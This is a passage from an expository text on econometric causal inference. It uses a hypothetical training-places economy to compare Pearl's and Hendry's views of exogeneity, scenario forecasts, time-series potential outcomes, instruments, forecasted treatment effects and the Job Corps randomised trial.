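In a similar simulation, Hendry and Santos compared changes in slopes with shifts in level. In one experiment, they changed every slope and intercept by at least ten times the standard deviation of the shocks, but chose the new values so that the long-run averages stayed the same. A standard break test at the 1 percent level detected the change in fewer than 15 percent of samples. In another experiment, they shifted only the intercepts, by five standard deviations for a single period, and the test detected the shift almost every time.

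For this reason they designed their test for shifts in level. It would easily detect a large, permanent increase in training places. It would probably miss the change in which local offices gained more freedom, even though the predictive coefficient would fall from 0.5 to 0, because the averages of places and unemployment would stay the same. Castle and colleagues suggest multiplying the steps by the regressor, which allows the slope to change at any date. In one artificial sample of 200 periods, this detected a temporary change in the policy coefficient that was barely visible in a graph. The method is promising, but a single sample is limited evidence.

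Every version of the test needs breaks. If the ministry has always set places in the same way, the forecaster has nothing to compare, however long the series is. Past breaks may also not resemble the policy the minister has in mind. An equation that held through small changes in the budget could still fail if the programme became ten times larger.

### Pearl's reading and Hendry's

Pearl asked many econometricians what they could conclude from being told that a variable was super exogenous, and how they would decide whether it was, given a complete model. Some replied that the concept no longer played any role, and others that it was very important but would take volumes to explain. Pearl's own answer is one line:

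P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x)

Super exogeneity in Pearl's sense requires that setting x to a value give the same distribution of y as observing x at that value, which it does when there is no confounding. The condition fails in the original training economy but holds in the second, where training does raise unemployment. The two economies have the same joint distribution, so we cannot tell from a joint distribution alone whether the condition holds.

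Hendry starts from the fact that an economy's joint distribution does not stay the same for long. If the process behind the regressor has changed drastically while the conditional model has not, the change has served as something like an experiment, and the model's stability is evidence that the relation is causal. When local offices gain more freedom, the slope falls to 0 in the first economy but stays at 0.5 in the second. Data from before and after the change can therefore distinguish two economies that were identical before it.

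However, this evidence can mislead when another shock coincides with the policy change. Suppose a crisis weakens demand, and parliament votes emergency money for training at the same time. The averages of u and v both rise by 1. Places rise by 2, and unemployment changes by −0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = +1, exactly as the forecaster's line predicts. A test for shifts in level would provide no grounds for rejecting the line, even though it gives the minister the wrong sign for the effect of adding places. The test may also reject an equation whose coefficient on places is causal, for example if a large employer happens to close in the month the ministry expands the programme.

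To treat a break as an experiment, the analyst must assume that whatever changed the regressor did not also change the other causes of the outcome. This assumption is about mechanisms and cannot be derived from the distributions alone. Pearl complains that definitions of super exogeneity refer to "changes" in the distribution of the regressor without saying whether these are interventions, new observations or a restructuring of the whole model.

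But Hendry's definition also requires the effect to stay the same when policy changes, and Pearl's equation leaves this condition out. Suppose the ministry drew the number of places by lot for several years. There would be no confounding, and a regression would give the true effect of training in those years. If the ministry then made a large programme permanent, employers might cut back their own training, and the effect would change. Pearl's do(x) replaces the equation for places and keeps all the others as they were, so it assumes that employers don't adapt in the way that worried Lucas.

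The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Castle and colleagues state that a policy model needs both genuine causal links and invariance, and neither Pearl nor Hendry would let the minister act on the +0.5. If the outcome's equation stays the same no matter who sets the regressor, and there is no confounding, the conditional model will still hold under a new policy rule. They disagree about where the causal knowledge comes from. Pearl wants the analyst to state the causal assumptions first and derive the answer from them, while Hendry expects past upheavals to reveal which equations are wrong. A ministry with one long series without upheavals can use only Pearl's approach, which requires knowing what officials were responding to.

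### When the gap between two forecasts is a policy effect

Ministries and central banks often present advice as two conditional forecasts, a baseline and a scenario in which one regressor takes a different path. Readers naturally interpret the difference as the effect of the policy. Hendry and Pretis (2023), in *Analysing differences between scenarios*, examine when this interpretation is correct.

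In a linear model, the gap between the two forecasts one period ahead is the regressor's coefficient times the change in the regressor. Shocks, starting values and everything else the forecasts share cancel out, which makes the gap look smooth and precise on a chart. Its t-statistic is the same as the coefficient's, however much the scenario changes the regressor. Testing whether the two paths differ significantly therefore adds no information to the original regression, and it doesn't show that the policy would work. Hendry and Pretis simulated a case in which the private sector changed its behaviour and cancelled out the policy, but the model still projected a clear gap.

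Whether the gap is right also depends on the other regressors. If the outcome depends on a policy variable with coefficient β1 and on a second variable with coefficient β2, and the second moves by π1 for each unit of the first, then

model with both, second variable held fixed: β1

model with the policy variable alone: β1 + β2·π1

In the training economy, the structural coefficient is −0.5 and the predictive coefficient is −0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = +0.5. The table shows the scenario of a thousand extra places under four assumptions about what the policy does.

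| What extra places do | True effect on unemployment | Places and demand, demand held fixed | Places alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave demand unchanged | −500 | −500 | +500 |
| Weaken demand by half their own amount | +500 | −500 | +500 |
| Alter the relation between places and demand | Depends on the new relation | −500 | +500 |
| Alter the unemployment equation itself | Depends on the new equation | −500 | +500 |

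The first row is the economy as described so far, and the complete equation is correct. In the second row, places cause weak demand, perhaps because the taxes that pay for them reduce spending. The simpler equation is then correct because it includes this indirect effect, while the complete one leaves it out by holding demand fixed. Hendry and Pretis give interest rates as an example. A central bank raises them to reduce demand and thereby inflation, so a scenario that held demand fixed would leave out most of the intended effect. The complete equation can still give the right answer if the analyst adds a second equation for how demand responds. In the last two rows, neither forecast is reliable.

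The working-paper version of Hendry and Pretis's *Analyzing Differences between Scenarios* tests for the third situation in a scenario for the share of wages in British national income, where unemployment is two percentage points lower after 2007 than it actually was. A model with unemployment alone gives a larger gap between scenarios than one that also includes inflation. The simpler model would be the better guide if unemployment affected inflation in a stable way. But the first stage of the invariance test found four shifts in unemployment between 1861 and 2006, and three of them also shifted the relation between unemployment and inflation. The joint test rejected invariance at the 0.1 percent level, so the gap from the simpler model is not a credible policy effect.

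Their second example is farm output in Indonesia, with 51 years of data. The scenario makes temperatures more variable by two standard deviations. Annual growth in output falls by 1.7 percentage points when the model includes rainfall and holds it fixed, and by 2.6 points when the model omits rainfall. Years with more variable temperatures have also had less rain, and the test did not reject the invariance of that relation, so Hendry and Pretis think the smaller figure is probably an understatement. When they add an equation for rainfall to the full model, the estimated fall is also 2.6 points.

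Least squares makes the two figures of 2.6 agree almost automatically, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The coefficient in the short regression equals the coefficient in the long one plus the indirect part, whatever the causes are. The test of invariance relied on only four unusual years. Hendry and Pretis acknowledge that a causal relation between temperature variability and rainfall is difficult to establish. If some third factor, such as El Niño, drives both, a rise in temperature variability from another source might leave rainfall unchanged, and 1.7 would then be the better estimate.

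## When a difference between two time-series predictions is a causal effect

Analysts who compare scenarios subtract one conditional forecast from another and read the gap as the effect of a policy. Carlson and Shephard (2026), in *When are time series predictions causal?*, work out when this reading is correct. Their main condition is about how officials chose the regressor's value, a question a forecaster can ignore.

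### Potential outcomes for a single series

Carlson and Shephard call the variable that someone sets the assignment. In the training example, it is the number of places, x(t). For each number a that officials could have chosen, there is a potential outcome Y(t+h; a), which is the unemployment that would have followed h months later. The effect of choosing a instead of a′ is

Y(t+h; a) − Y(t+h; a′)

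Officials choose only one number each month, so at most one of these two outcomes appears in the data. Because a country has only one unemployment series, any comparison has to be between different months.

If the effect takes more than a month, the analyst must also decide what happens to later assignments. In Carlson and Shephard's main definition, officials depart from their habits once, in month t, and afterwards react as usual to whatever unemployment results. Take a version of the economy in which officials respond to published unemployment and the coefficient on places is structural:

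y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) − 0.5 x(t) + e(t)

x(t) = 0.6 y(t−1) + v(t)

A thousand extra places lower unemployment by 500 in the same month. Half of that reduction, 250, would carry over to the next month. But officials see the lower unemployment and open 300 fewer places, which raises unemployment by 150 and leaves a reduction of only 100.

| Effect on unemployment of 1,000 extra places in month t | Later places respond as usual | Later places stay as they would have been |
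|---|---|---|
| Month t | −500 | −500 |
| Month t+1 | −100 | −250 |
| Month t+2 | −20 | −125 |

Carlson and Shephard call the effects in the middle column total and those in the last column direct. Their central result is about total effects, which depend on the ministry's habits. A minister who plans to add places now and stop officials from cutting back later needs the direct effects. Estimating those requires treating several months of places as a single assignment.

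### The condition that makes the difference causal

Let c(t) stand for whatever else the analyst has recorded about month t before officials choose x(t), and let "past" stand for all the data from earlier months. The condition is that, for every possible number of places a,

x(t) ⊥ Y(t+h; a) | past, c(t)

where ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, among months with the same recorded past and the same c(t), the number of places that officials chose is unrelated to how unemployment would have turned out under any given number. If so,

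E[y(t+h) | x(t) = a, past, c(t)] − E[y(t+h) | x(t) = a′, past, c(t)]

equals the average effect of choosing a instead of a′ in such months.

In months when officials chose a, actual unemployment is Y(t+h; a), so the first expectation is the average of Y(t+h; a) over those months. The condition implies that this average equals the average over all months with the same past and the same c(t), whatever officials chose. The same holds for a′, so the difference between the two expectations is the average effect.

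A forecaster uses each of the two expectations on its own. The first is the best prediction for months in which officials choose a, and the forecaster uses it only in those months. The forecast doesn't depend on what would have happened under a different choice, so forecasting doesn't require the condition.

In the original training economy, the potential outcome one month later is

Y(t+1; a) = −0.5a + 2u(t) + e(t+1)

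Places are u(t) + v(t), so their covariance with this potential outcome is 2 and the condition fails. Data on earlier months cannot help because weakness in demand, u, is new each month. Once the analyst records u, the only reason places differ between months with the same u is v, which is unrelated to everything else in the potential outcome. The condition then holds. For a thousand extra places compared with none, the differences between predictions are:

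u unobserved: 0.5 − 0 = +0.5

u recorded and equal to 1: 1.5 − 2 = −0.5

If v were always zero, the ministry would follow its rule perfectly and places would equal u. No two months with the same demand would then have different numbers of places to compare, so recording u would be useless. Carlson and Shephard therefore also require some randomness in the assignment, given the recorded information.

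Data on places and unemployment alone cannot show whether the condition holds, because the two economies have identical joint distributions and it holds in only one of them. Finding Granger causality does not establish the condition either.

Analysts can try to meet the condition by recording more variables. In *Semiparametric Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects from Observational Time Series*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that any number of variables would be enough for American interest rates, because the Federal Reserve responds not only to hundreds of indicators but also to private forecasts that never enter the public record. They add that the recorded variables must date from before the policy decision. For example, an analyst might compare months in which the same number of vacancies were filled after the courses ended. If the courses reduce unemployment by helping people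 fill those vacancies, this comparison would remove much of the effect.

### Looking for the random part of a policy

When macroeconomists cannot record everything that influenced a decision, they usually look for a part of the decision that was unrelated to the state of the economy. In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics Using External Instruments*, Stock and Watson (2018) describe the ideal experiment, in which a central bank would set its interest rate by its usual rule and then add a randomly chosen amount. Repeating this over the years would show how the economy responds to the random amounts.

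Macroeconomists call such an unpredictable and independent influence a shock, and the path of its effects over time an impulse response. In the training economy, v is the shock to places. Regressing next month's unemployment on v gives a slope of −0.5, and the analyst doesn't need to know u.

*Dynamic Local Average Treatment Effects in Time Series* (2025) uses two simultaneous equations to show that the effect of a shock can differ from the effect of the policy variable. Suppose each place changes unemployment by β, and officials respond within the month by adding places at a rate of a per additional unemployed person. A shock of one place then changes unemployment by β/(1 − aβ). With β = −0.5 and a = 0.6, a shock of 1,000 places lowers unemployment by only 385, because officials cut back as unemployment falls and the month ends with 769 extra places. Dividing 385 by 769 recovers the reduction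 of 0.5 per place.

### Ordering the variables

A vector autoregression predicts each variable from the past values of all the variables, and the prediction error is that month's surprise. Surprises in different variables tend to be correlated, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which caused which. The most common rule puts the variables in order and assumes that each can affect those below it within the month, but not those above it. The analyst then removes the part of each surprise that can be explained by surprises in the variables above it, and treats the rest as a shock.

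This requires the variables to be in the right order and the system to include every relevant variable. In the training economy, a system with only places and unemployment gives a response of +0.5 in next month's unemployment whichever variable comes first, because the surprise in places still contains u. Adding u to the system and ordering it before places leaves only v as the shock, and the response becomes −0.5.

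Baker, Bloom and Davis used an ordering to study uncertainty about economic policy, which they measured by counting newspaper articles that mention uncertainty, the economy and policy. *Causality versus Serial Correlation* (Andriollo, 2026) reconstructs their shock from five monthly US series for 1985 to 2019. The uncertainty index comes first, followed by share prices, the Federal Reserve's interest rate, employment and industrial production. With this order, news about policy can move share prices within the month, but a crash in share prices cannot raise policy uncertainty until the next month. That seems doubtful, since newspapers report crashes immediately.

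Andriollo checks a different requirement, that past data omitted from the system should not predict the shock. Andriollo calls this weak exogeneity but defines it in terms of an error, not parameters of interest. The omitted data are eight factors, each a weighted combination of series from a database of 134 monthly indicators.

The usual test adds up the squared correlations between the current shock and earlier values of the factors. It can reject too often when shocks affect later values of the factors, as genuine shocks are expected to. In Andriollo's simulations, it rejected valid shocks up to three times as often as it should have. Andriollo's version removes the terms that cause this problem. It still rejects the policy-uncertainty shock, but only at the 10 percent level and with more than about two years of lags.

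The failure changes one of the conclusions about inflation. Diercks, Hsu and Tamoni used the shock to test whether a second consecutive month of rising uncertainty does more damage than the first. They estimated that the second shock's additional effect on the price level was slightly negative. When Andriollo adds two lags of the eight factors as controls, that effect becomes clearly positive. Higher prices together with lower industrial production suggest that uncertainty acts like a disruption to supply rather than a fall in demand. But the average response of prices, which ignores whether shocks come in succession, hardly changes, so the new result depends on comparing particular sequences of shocks.

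Passing Andriollo's test would not have made the shock valid, because the test can detect influences from earlier months but not a confounder that affects the shock and the outcome in the same month. In the original training economy, nothing from the past predicts the number of places, so an analyst who treated the number of places itself as a shock would pass the test and still get +0.5.

### Shocks from documents and market prices

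Other researchers measure shocks without estimating a system. In 2004, Christina and David Romer used records of the Federal Reserve's meetings to establish which interest rate changes it had intended, then removed the part of those changes that its internal forecasts could explain. The remaining changes should not be responses to the expected state of the economy, provided the forecasts contain everything that policymakers knew and acted on.

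Another way to measure the unexpected part of a central bank's decision is to use the change in the prices of interest rate contracts around the announcement, since those prices already reflect what traders expect beforehand. This works if no other news arrives at the same time and the announcement reveals nothing new about the economy. The second requirement is hard to meet, because traders may take an unexpected rate rise as a sign that the central bank has seen evidence of a boom. In the training example, employers would similarly infer from an unexpected increase in places that officials think demand is weak. Jarociński and Karadi try to separate news about policy from news about the economy by using share prices, which tend to fall when policy tightens but rise on good economic news.

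Andriollo applied the check for predictability to eight series of monetary policy shocks and three of uncertainty shocks, using four sets of omitted factors. Three of the monetary series passed, including one by Aruoba and Drechsel that uses machine learning to analyse language. The other eight series failed for at least one set of factors. One of these eight was a series from which Bauer and Swanson had already removed everything predictable from data available before the announcement.

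With eleven series, four sets of factors and many possible lag lengths, some of these failures probably arose by chance. The results are a good reason to add controls but weak evidence against any single series.

Even a valid measure usually contains errors. Suppose an analyst reads the training ministry's minutes and scores the reasons for each month's decision that were unrelated to demand. The score is z(t) = v(t) + m(t), where m is an independent reading error with variance 1. A regression of next month's unemployment on the score has a slope of −0.25, half the true effect, because half the variance of the score is error.

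### Instruments from outside the system

Stock and Watson's remedy is to treat such a measure as an instrument for the shock instead of the shock itself. The analyst divides the covariance of the instrument with the later outcome by its covariance with the policy variable:

cov(y(t+1), z(t)) / cov(x(t), z(t)) = −0.5 / 1 = −0.5

The reading error affects neither covariance, so it does no harm beyond making the estimate less precise.

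The instrument must be correlated with the shock of interest, uncorrelated with all other shocks in the same month, and uncorrelated with shocks in every other month. The third condition is needed in time series because next year's unemployment depends on the whole history of shocks, so an instrument correlated with last month's shock would also pick up some of that shock's effects.

Researchers can partly check the third condition by testing whether past data predict the instrument. Stock and Watson discuss an instrument that Gertler and Karadi built from market reactions to the Federal Reserve's announcements. Its construction makes neighbouring months correlated, which violates the condition. Stock and Watson suggest adding earlier values of the instrument as controls, which is enough if the only past shocks related to the instrument are past values of the same shock.

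Nobody can test the second condition with a single instrument, and even a small violation can be serious. If the analyst's score also picks up k units of weak demand, so that z(t) = v(t) + k·u(t) + m(t), the estimate becomes

−0.5 + 2k/(1 + k)

With k = 0.2, the estimate is −0.17, a third of the true effect. With k = 0.33 it is about zero, and for larger k it has the wrong sign.

Researchers who have an instrument can compute the ratio separately for each horizon, or they can use the instrument only for the effect in the first month and project the later effects with a vector autoregression. The second method is more precise, but it requires invertibility, which means that current and past values of the variables in the system are enough to recover the shocks. Stock and Watson explain that knowing the true shocks would not improve a forecast made with an invertible system.

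The two-variable training system clearly lacks this property, since learning u would reduce the forecaster's mean squared error from 3 to 1. With the valid score as the instrument, the methods give these effects per place on the following month's unemployment:

ratio computed directly: −0.5

instrument combined with the vector autoregression: +0.5

The instrument correctly shows that places have no effect on unemployment in the same month. But for the next month, the autoregression uses its own coefficient, the forecaster's +0.5. Stock and Watson propose a formal test based on the difference between the two estimates. A large difference suggests that the system is missing information.

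The direct method does not always avoid the problem. If the instrument is related to several kinds of past shocks, the analyst may try to remove their influence by controlling for lagged economic data. Stock and Watson show that this generally works only if the data reveal those shocks, which again requires invertibility.

Yu and colleagues try to make such controls more complete. They use the Romers' series as an instrument for American monetary policy, with 468 months of data and 1,464 lagged economic variables as controls. Because they have more controls than months, they use double machine learning, which Heinisch and colleagues applied to German growth forecasts. For each block of months, they make predictions with a model trained on other months, and they leave a gap between that block and the training months because neighbouring months are related.

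They find that tighter policy reduces housing starts, but only after a delay. This result held under several changes to the method. They also studied inflation, unemployment and industrial production, but describe the decline in housing starts as the clearest pattern. Even with the controls, the Romers' series is not a valid instrument if it still reflects information that only the Federal Reserve had.

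The calculations so far assume that a policy has the same effect every month. Carlson and Shephard let the effect vary, in a setting where the instrument and the policy are both yes-or-no variables. The ratio then gives the average effect in periods when the instrument would have changed the decision, as long as it never pushes the decision in the opposite direction. For example, suppose a shortage of instructors forces the ministry to cancel courses during booms, but the ministry always finds enough staff in slumps. Using the shortage as an instrument would give the effect of training in booms, although the minister probably wants to know its effect in slumps.

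### Forecasting what would have happened without a policy

Shocks and instruments are of little use when a government introduces a policy only once and for everybody. Analysts can instead fit a model to data from before the policy and forecast what would have happened without it. The forecast error, which is the actual outcome minus the forecast, is the estimated effect of the policy.

An evaluator must therefore avoid some good forecasting practices. Suppose a permanent programme lowers unemployment by 500. With an intercept correction, the gap between forecast and actual unemployment would be 500 on average in the first month and zero after that, as though the programme had stopped working. The evaluator also cannot use later values of regressors that the programme may have changed, such as vacancies, because the forecast would then include some of the programme's effects.

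Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, study this method for a policy that covers many people or places at once. They forecast each one from its own history and average the gaps. They argue that these forecasts should above all be unbiased, meaning right on average, even if individual errors are large.

Suppose a programme lowers the unemployment rate by half a percentage point in each of 400 towns. An analyst can choose between two forecasting methods, and the forecast errors are independent across towns.

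| | Unbiased method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in each town's forecast | 0 | 0.5 too low |
| Standard deviation of each town's error | 2 | 1 |
| Mean squared error for each town | 4 | 1.25 |
| Expected estimate of the programme's effect | −0.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of that estimate | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Most forecasters would choose the second method, but it would lead the minister to conclude that the programme did nothing. Averaging over 400 towns removes most of the random error but none of the bias.

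Botosaru and colleagues show that simple forecasts can be unbiased without a correct model of each series. A forecaster can fit a constant, a straight line or a curve to the last few observations before the policy and extend it. A constant fitted to one observation is the last-value forecast, and a line through two observations extends the latest change. These forecasts are right on average if outcomes fluctuate around a fixed mean, follow a random walk or combine the two. If there is also a deterministic trend, the fitted curve must be flexible enough to follow it.

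More flexible curves make the estimates noisier. If outcomes vary independently around a fixed mean, the variance of the forecast error is 2 times the variance of the outcome when the forecast repeats the last value, 6 times when it extends a line through the last two points, and 20 times when it extends a quadratic curve through the last three. Botosaru and colleagues recommend using short histories, because the series may have behaved differently earlier, and suggest reporting results for several curves. In their simulations, forecasts from a model with other variables were sensitive to mistakes in the model, and even when the model was right, these forecasts performed only about as well as the simple curves.

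Simple forecasts can still mislead if governments introduce policies in response to bad outcomes. Suppose unemployment is temporarily 12,000 above normal and would fall halfway back to normal by the next month without any programme. If the ministry then starts a useless programme, measuring its effect against the last-value forecast will give a false reduction of 6,000. Averaging over towns would not remove this error if they were all in the same slump.

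With a single national series, the analyst can average only over months, so forecast accuracy matters again. If monthly forecast errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1,000, a programme that lowers unemployment by 500 can't be distinguished from forecast error in any one month. Over 16 months, the average error has a standard deviation of 250, half the size of the effect. But the average difference can be attributed to the programme only if nothing else changed the level of unemployment during those 16 months.

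The average gap in level may not be all that matters, because a policy can also change how persistent or volatile a series is. A training programme, for example, might make slumps shorter without much effect on unemployment in normal times. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi, Karwa and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines potential outcomes as entire paths, and applies this approach to COVID-19 lockdowns.

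### Machine learning instead of a comparison group

Cerqua, Letta and Menchetti (2022), in *Causal inference and policy evaluation without a control group*, automate the choice of forecasting model. Their machine learning control method trains several algorithms on data from before the policy, tests each on periods left out of training, and uses the most accurate to forecast what outcomes would have been without the policy. The gaps between actual and forecast outcomes are the estimated effects. Because the method produces an estimate for each place, researchers can examine where the effects were largest.

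The method allows people and places to affect one another. If a programme in one town draws workers from a neighbouring town, the second town is a poor comparison for the first. Forecasting each town from its own past avoids this problem, and the gap includes the programme's direct effect and any effects that spread from neighbouring towns.

Choosing the most accurate algorithm conflicts with the advice of Botosaru and colleagues, since many algorithms are designed to allow some bias in order to reduce overall error. Cerqua and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. They think the simple curves suit cases where only the outcome is available, and their own method suits cases with many other variables. It would be sensible to check the average error in the left-out periods as well as the squared error, because an algorithm whose predictions are consistently too low before the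 policy will probably distort the estimated effect.

Cerqua and colleagues used the method to estimate the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on pupils' performance in Italian local labour markets. Performance generally fell, and it fell more in areas that already had higher unemployment, more inequality and lower levels of education. The forecasts represent a world without the pandemic, so the gap between forecast and actual performance combines the effects of school closures, illness, lost family income and everything else the pandemic brought. The results therefore do not show how much of the fall came from closing schools.

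These methods can isolate the effect of one policy only if nothing else that the model could not forecast changed the outcome at the same time. Cerqua and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested directly. Analysts can pretend that the policy started earlier and check that the estimated effect is zero, but this only shows that the model worked in a period with no known shock.

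An unrelated event that coincides with a policy change can outweigh the policy's effect. In the training economy, suppose a large employer closes in the month the minister permanently adds a thousand places. The programme lowers unemployment by 500 and the closure raises it by 3,000. A perfect model of the old economy would give an average gap of +2,500, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the programme raised unemployment. If every town suffered a similar closure, data on more towns would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

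Botosaru and colleagues suggest a partial remedy when some people or places did not receive the policy, even if they are too different for an ordinary comparison. The analyst computes the gap between actual and forecast outcomes for each group, then subtracts the gap in the group without the policy from the gap in the group with it. If the closure raised unemployment by 3 percentage points in both groups and the programme lowered it by 0.5 in one, the gaps are 3 and 2.5, and the difference is −0.5, the programme's effect. The groups may have had different trends before the policy, because each has its own forecast. But the unexpected event must have affected both groups equally on average, and the policy must not have affected the group without it.

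A randomly chosen control group is affected by whatever else happens after a policy starts, while a model fitted beforehand contains no information about those events. The economist Hal Varian has written that "a good predictive model can be better than a randomly-chosen control group". This could be true when little else changes, because a model may then predict outcomes more precisely than a small control group.

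## Random assignment of individuals and the test it provides

With records on individual people, known as micro data, an evaluator can compare jobseekers who are in training with those who are not in the same month. The evaluator no longer has to compare different months or forecast what would have happened without a programme. Both groups face the same economy, so events such as the closure of a large employer cancel out of the comparison, as long as they affect both groups equally. Whether the comparison is valid then depends on why some people got training and others did not.

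### Selection bias

For each jobseeker, let D be 1 if the person takes the course and 0 otherwise. Let Y(1) be the person's outcome with the course and Y(0) the outcome without it. In this example, the outcome is 1 if the person is still unemployed next month and 0 if not, so an average outcome is a share of people. As with the potential outcomes for a month, only one of the two ever appears in the data, so evaluators estimate averages:

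average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

effect on the treated = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1]

The average treatment effect covers all jobseekers, and the effect on the treated covers only those who take the course. The simplest estimate of either is the difference between the average outcomes of people who took the course and people who did not. Abadie, Angrist and Imbens (1999), in *Instrumental Variables Estimates of the Effect of Subsidized Training on the Quantiles*, split this raw difference into two parts by adding and subtracting E[Y(0) | D = 1]:

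raw difference = E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]

= {E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]}

The first pair of braces contains the effect on the treated. The second contains the selection bias, which is the difference there would have been between the two groups if nobody had taken the course.

Suppose there are 1,000 jobseekers, half with poor prospects and half with good ones, and caseworkers mostly send people with poor prospects on the course.

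| | Poor prospects | Good prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Still unemployed without the course | 90% | 50% |
| Still unemployed with the course | 30% | 10% |
| Number who take the course, out of 500 | 400 | 100 |

The course lowers the unemployment rate by 60 percentage points among people with poor prospects and by 40 points among the rest, so the average treatment effect is −50 points. The effect on the treated is −56 points because most trainees have poor prospects. But the raw difference is only −32 points, since 26 percent of trainees are still unemployed the next month, compared with 58 percent of the people the caseworkers left out. Selection bias accounts for the 24-point gap between the raw difference and the effect on the treated, because 82 percent of the trainees would have been unemployed without the course.

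A forecaster has no reason to remove this bias. To predict how many of the current trainees will be unemployed next month, the forecaster needs the actual figure of 26 percent, which reflects both the course and the caseworkers' choices. Starting from the 58 percent among the others and subtracting the true effect of 56 points would give a forecast of 2 percent.

Now suppose the ministry fills the 500 places by lottery. D is then independent of Y(0) and Y(1), so the expected value of Y(0) is the same for winners and losers, and the selection bias is zero. The effect on the treated also equals the average treatment effect, because the winners are a random sample of all jobseekers. On average, 20 percent of the winners and 70 percent of the losers will be unemployed next month, a difference of −50 percentage points. A single draw may give more places to people with good prospects, but the standard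 error of the difference, which accounts for this chance variation, is only about 3 points. If a slump added 5 points to everyone's risk of unemployment, the figures would be 25 and 75 percent, and the difference would still be −50 points.

An effect of −50 percentage points means that a thousand training places filled by lottery would reduce unemployment by 500 people, provided the course doesn't change anyone else's chances of finding work. This is the structural coefficient of −0.5 from the training economy, where the regression on the national series gave +0.5. In the lottery, weak demand affects winners and losers alike, so the evaluator doesn't need to measure it.

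### The Job Corps trial

Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell (2006), in *National Job Corps Study and Longer-Term Follow-Up Study*, used this method to evaluate Job Corps, a large American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. Most participants live at a training centre, where they take vocational and school classes for about eight months on average. From late 1994 to early 1996, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 81,000 eligible applicants, almost everyone who applied in the mainland United States. They barred a control group of 5,977 from Job Corps for three years and followed 9,409 of those who were free to enrol. The two groups looked alike before the programme. Of 94 comparisons between them, 5 were significant at the 5 percent level, about as many as one would expect by chance.

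About 73 percent of the programme group enrolled in Job Corps, as did 1.4 percent of the control group despite being barred. The control group could train elsewhere, and 72 percent of them had some education or training within four years, compared with 93 percent of the programme group. The trial therefore compares Job Corps with whatever else its applicants could find.

After four years, 38 percent of the programme group had a vocational certificate, compared with 15 percent of the control group, and 29 percent had been arrested, against 33 percent of the control group. The programme group earned less at first because many were still at the centres. In the fourth year they earned an average of $211 a week, while the control group earned $195. Schochet and colleagues estimate from this difference that Job Corps raised its participants' earnings by about $1,150 that year, or 12 percent.

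These figures come from interviews, and tax records gave a much smaller effect. For 1998, the estimated gain per participant was $1,350 in the survey but $302 in the tax records. Earnings reported in interviews were about 75 percent higher than those in the records, partly because of undeclared casual work. Only 80 percent of the sample completed the last interview, and according to the tax records, the programme had raised earnings more for them than for those who did not. Random assignment makes the original groups comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that the people who still respond four years later are comparable across groups or typical of the full sample.

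From 1999 onwards, even the small gain in the tax records disappeared. The estimates for the next six years ranged from −$25 to +$107 per participant, and none was statistically significant. Schochet (2018), in *National Job Corps Study*, extended the tax data to 2015, when the applicants were between 36 and 44 years old. The estimated effect on participants' annual earnings was $383, with a standard error of $538 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −$670 to +$1,440. The estimated effect on the share in work was 0.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. The earnings data are therefore consistent with no lasting effect, but also with a gain of up to 9 percent of the control group's average of $16,314.

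Schochet sees evidence of lasting benefits for people who had applied at ages 20 to 24. In 2015, their employment rate was 4.2 percentage points higher because of the programme, and fewer of them received disability benefits. The employment estimate has a standard error of 2.4 points, so it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Their earnings gain of $1,265 has a standard error of $1,148. CLEAR's *Long-run labor market effects of the Job Corps program* (2026), a review for the US Labor Department, gives the trial its highest rating for causal evidence but warns that Schochet did not correct for testing many related outcomes. The website Straight Talk on Evidence criticizes a later article on the same data for presenting the findings as positive in its abstract.

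The criticism seems justified. In 2013 and 2014, the estimated effect on employment for people who had applied at 18 or 19 was −4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. The statistical evidence that the program harmed this group is stronger than the evidence that it helped the older group. Anyone who believes one of these results should probably take the other seriously too, though both may be due to chance.

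### Being offered a place and taking it

A ministry can offer training at random, but it usually cannot force people to attend. In the Job Corps trial, 27 percent of the programme group never enrolled. Leaving them out of the analysis would bring back selection bias, because they chose not to enrol and nobody knows which members of the control group would have made the same choice.

Suppose that in the jobseekers' lottery, all the winners with poor prospects take the course, but half of those with good prospects do not, perhaps because they expect to find a job soon anyway. Three quarters of the winners then take part, and the effect on them is −53 points. Unemployment next month is 23 percent among participants, 50 percent among winners who stayed away, 30 percent among all winners and 70 percent among losers. The evaluator could compare these groups in several ways:

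participants and winners who stayed away: 23 − 50 = −27

participants and losers: 23 − 70 = −47

all winners and all losers: 30 − 70 = −40

Only the comparison of all winners with all losers is free of selection bias. It gives the effect of the offer, which is smaller than the effect of the course because a quarter of the winners did not take it. If an unused offer changes nothing, the whole difference of −40 comes from the three quarters who took part, so the effect on them is

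−40 / 0.75 = −53

The offer serves as an instrument here. When the instrument is a yes-or-no variable, the ratio of covariances that macroeconomists use with policy shocks becomes

(average outcome if offered − average outcome if not offered) / (share taking part if offered − share taking part if not offered)

Schochet and colleagues used this formula for Job Corps. In the survey, people with an offer earned $972 more in 1998 than those without one, and their participation rate was about 0.72 higher. The effect per participant is therefore $972/0.72 = $1,350.

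The lottery ensures that the offer is unrelated to people's prospects, but the formula also requires that the offer affect outcomes only through participation. That requirement would fail if, for example, someone turned down a job while waiting for a place and then never enrolled. Schochet and colleagues think an unused offer is unlikely to have much influence on earnings years later.

When some people in the control group join the programme, the ratio gives the average effect on "compliers", people who take part only if they receive an offer. Imbens and Angrist proved this in 1994 for offers that never discourage anyone from taking part. Carlson and Shephard's result for yes-or-no policies is the time-series version. If nobody can enrol without an offer, all participants are compliers, and the ratio gives the average effect on the treated.

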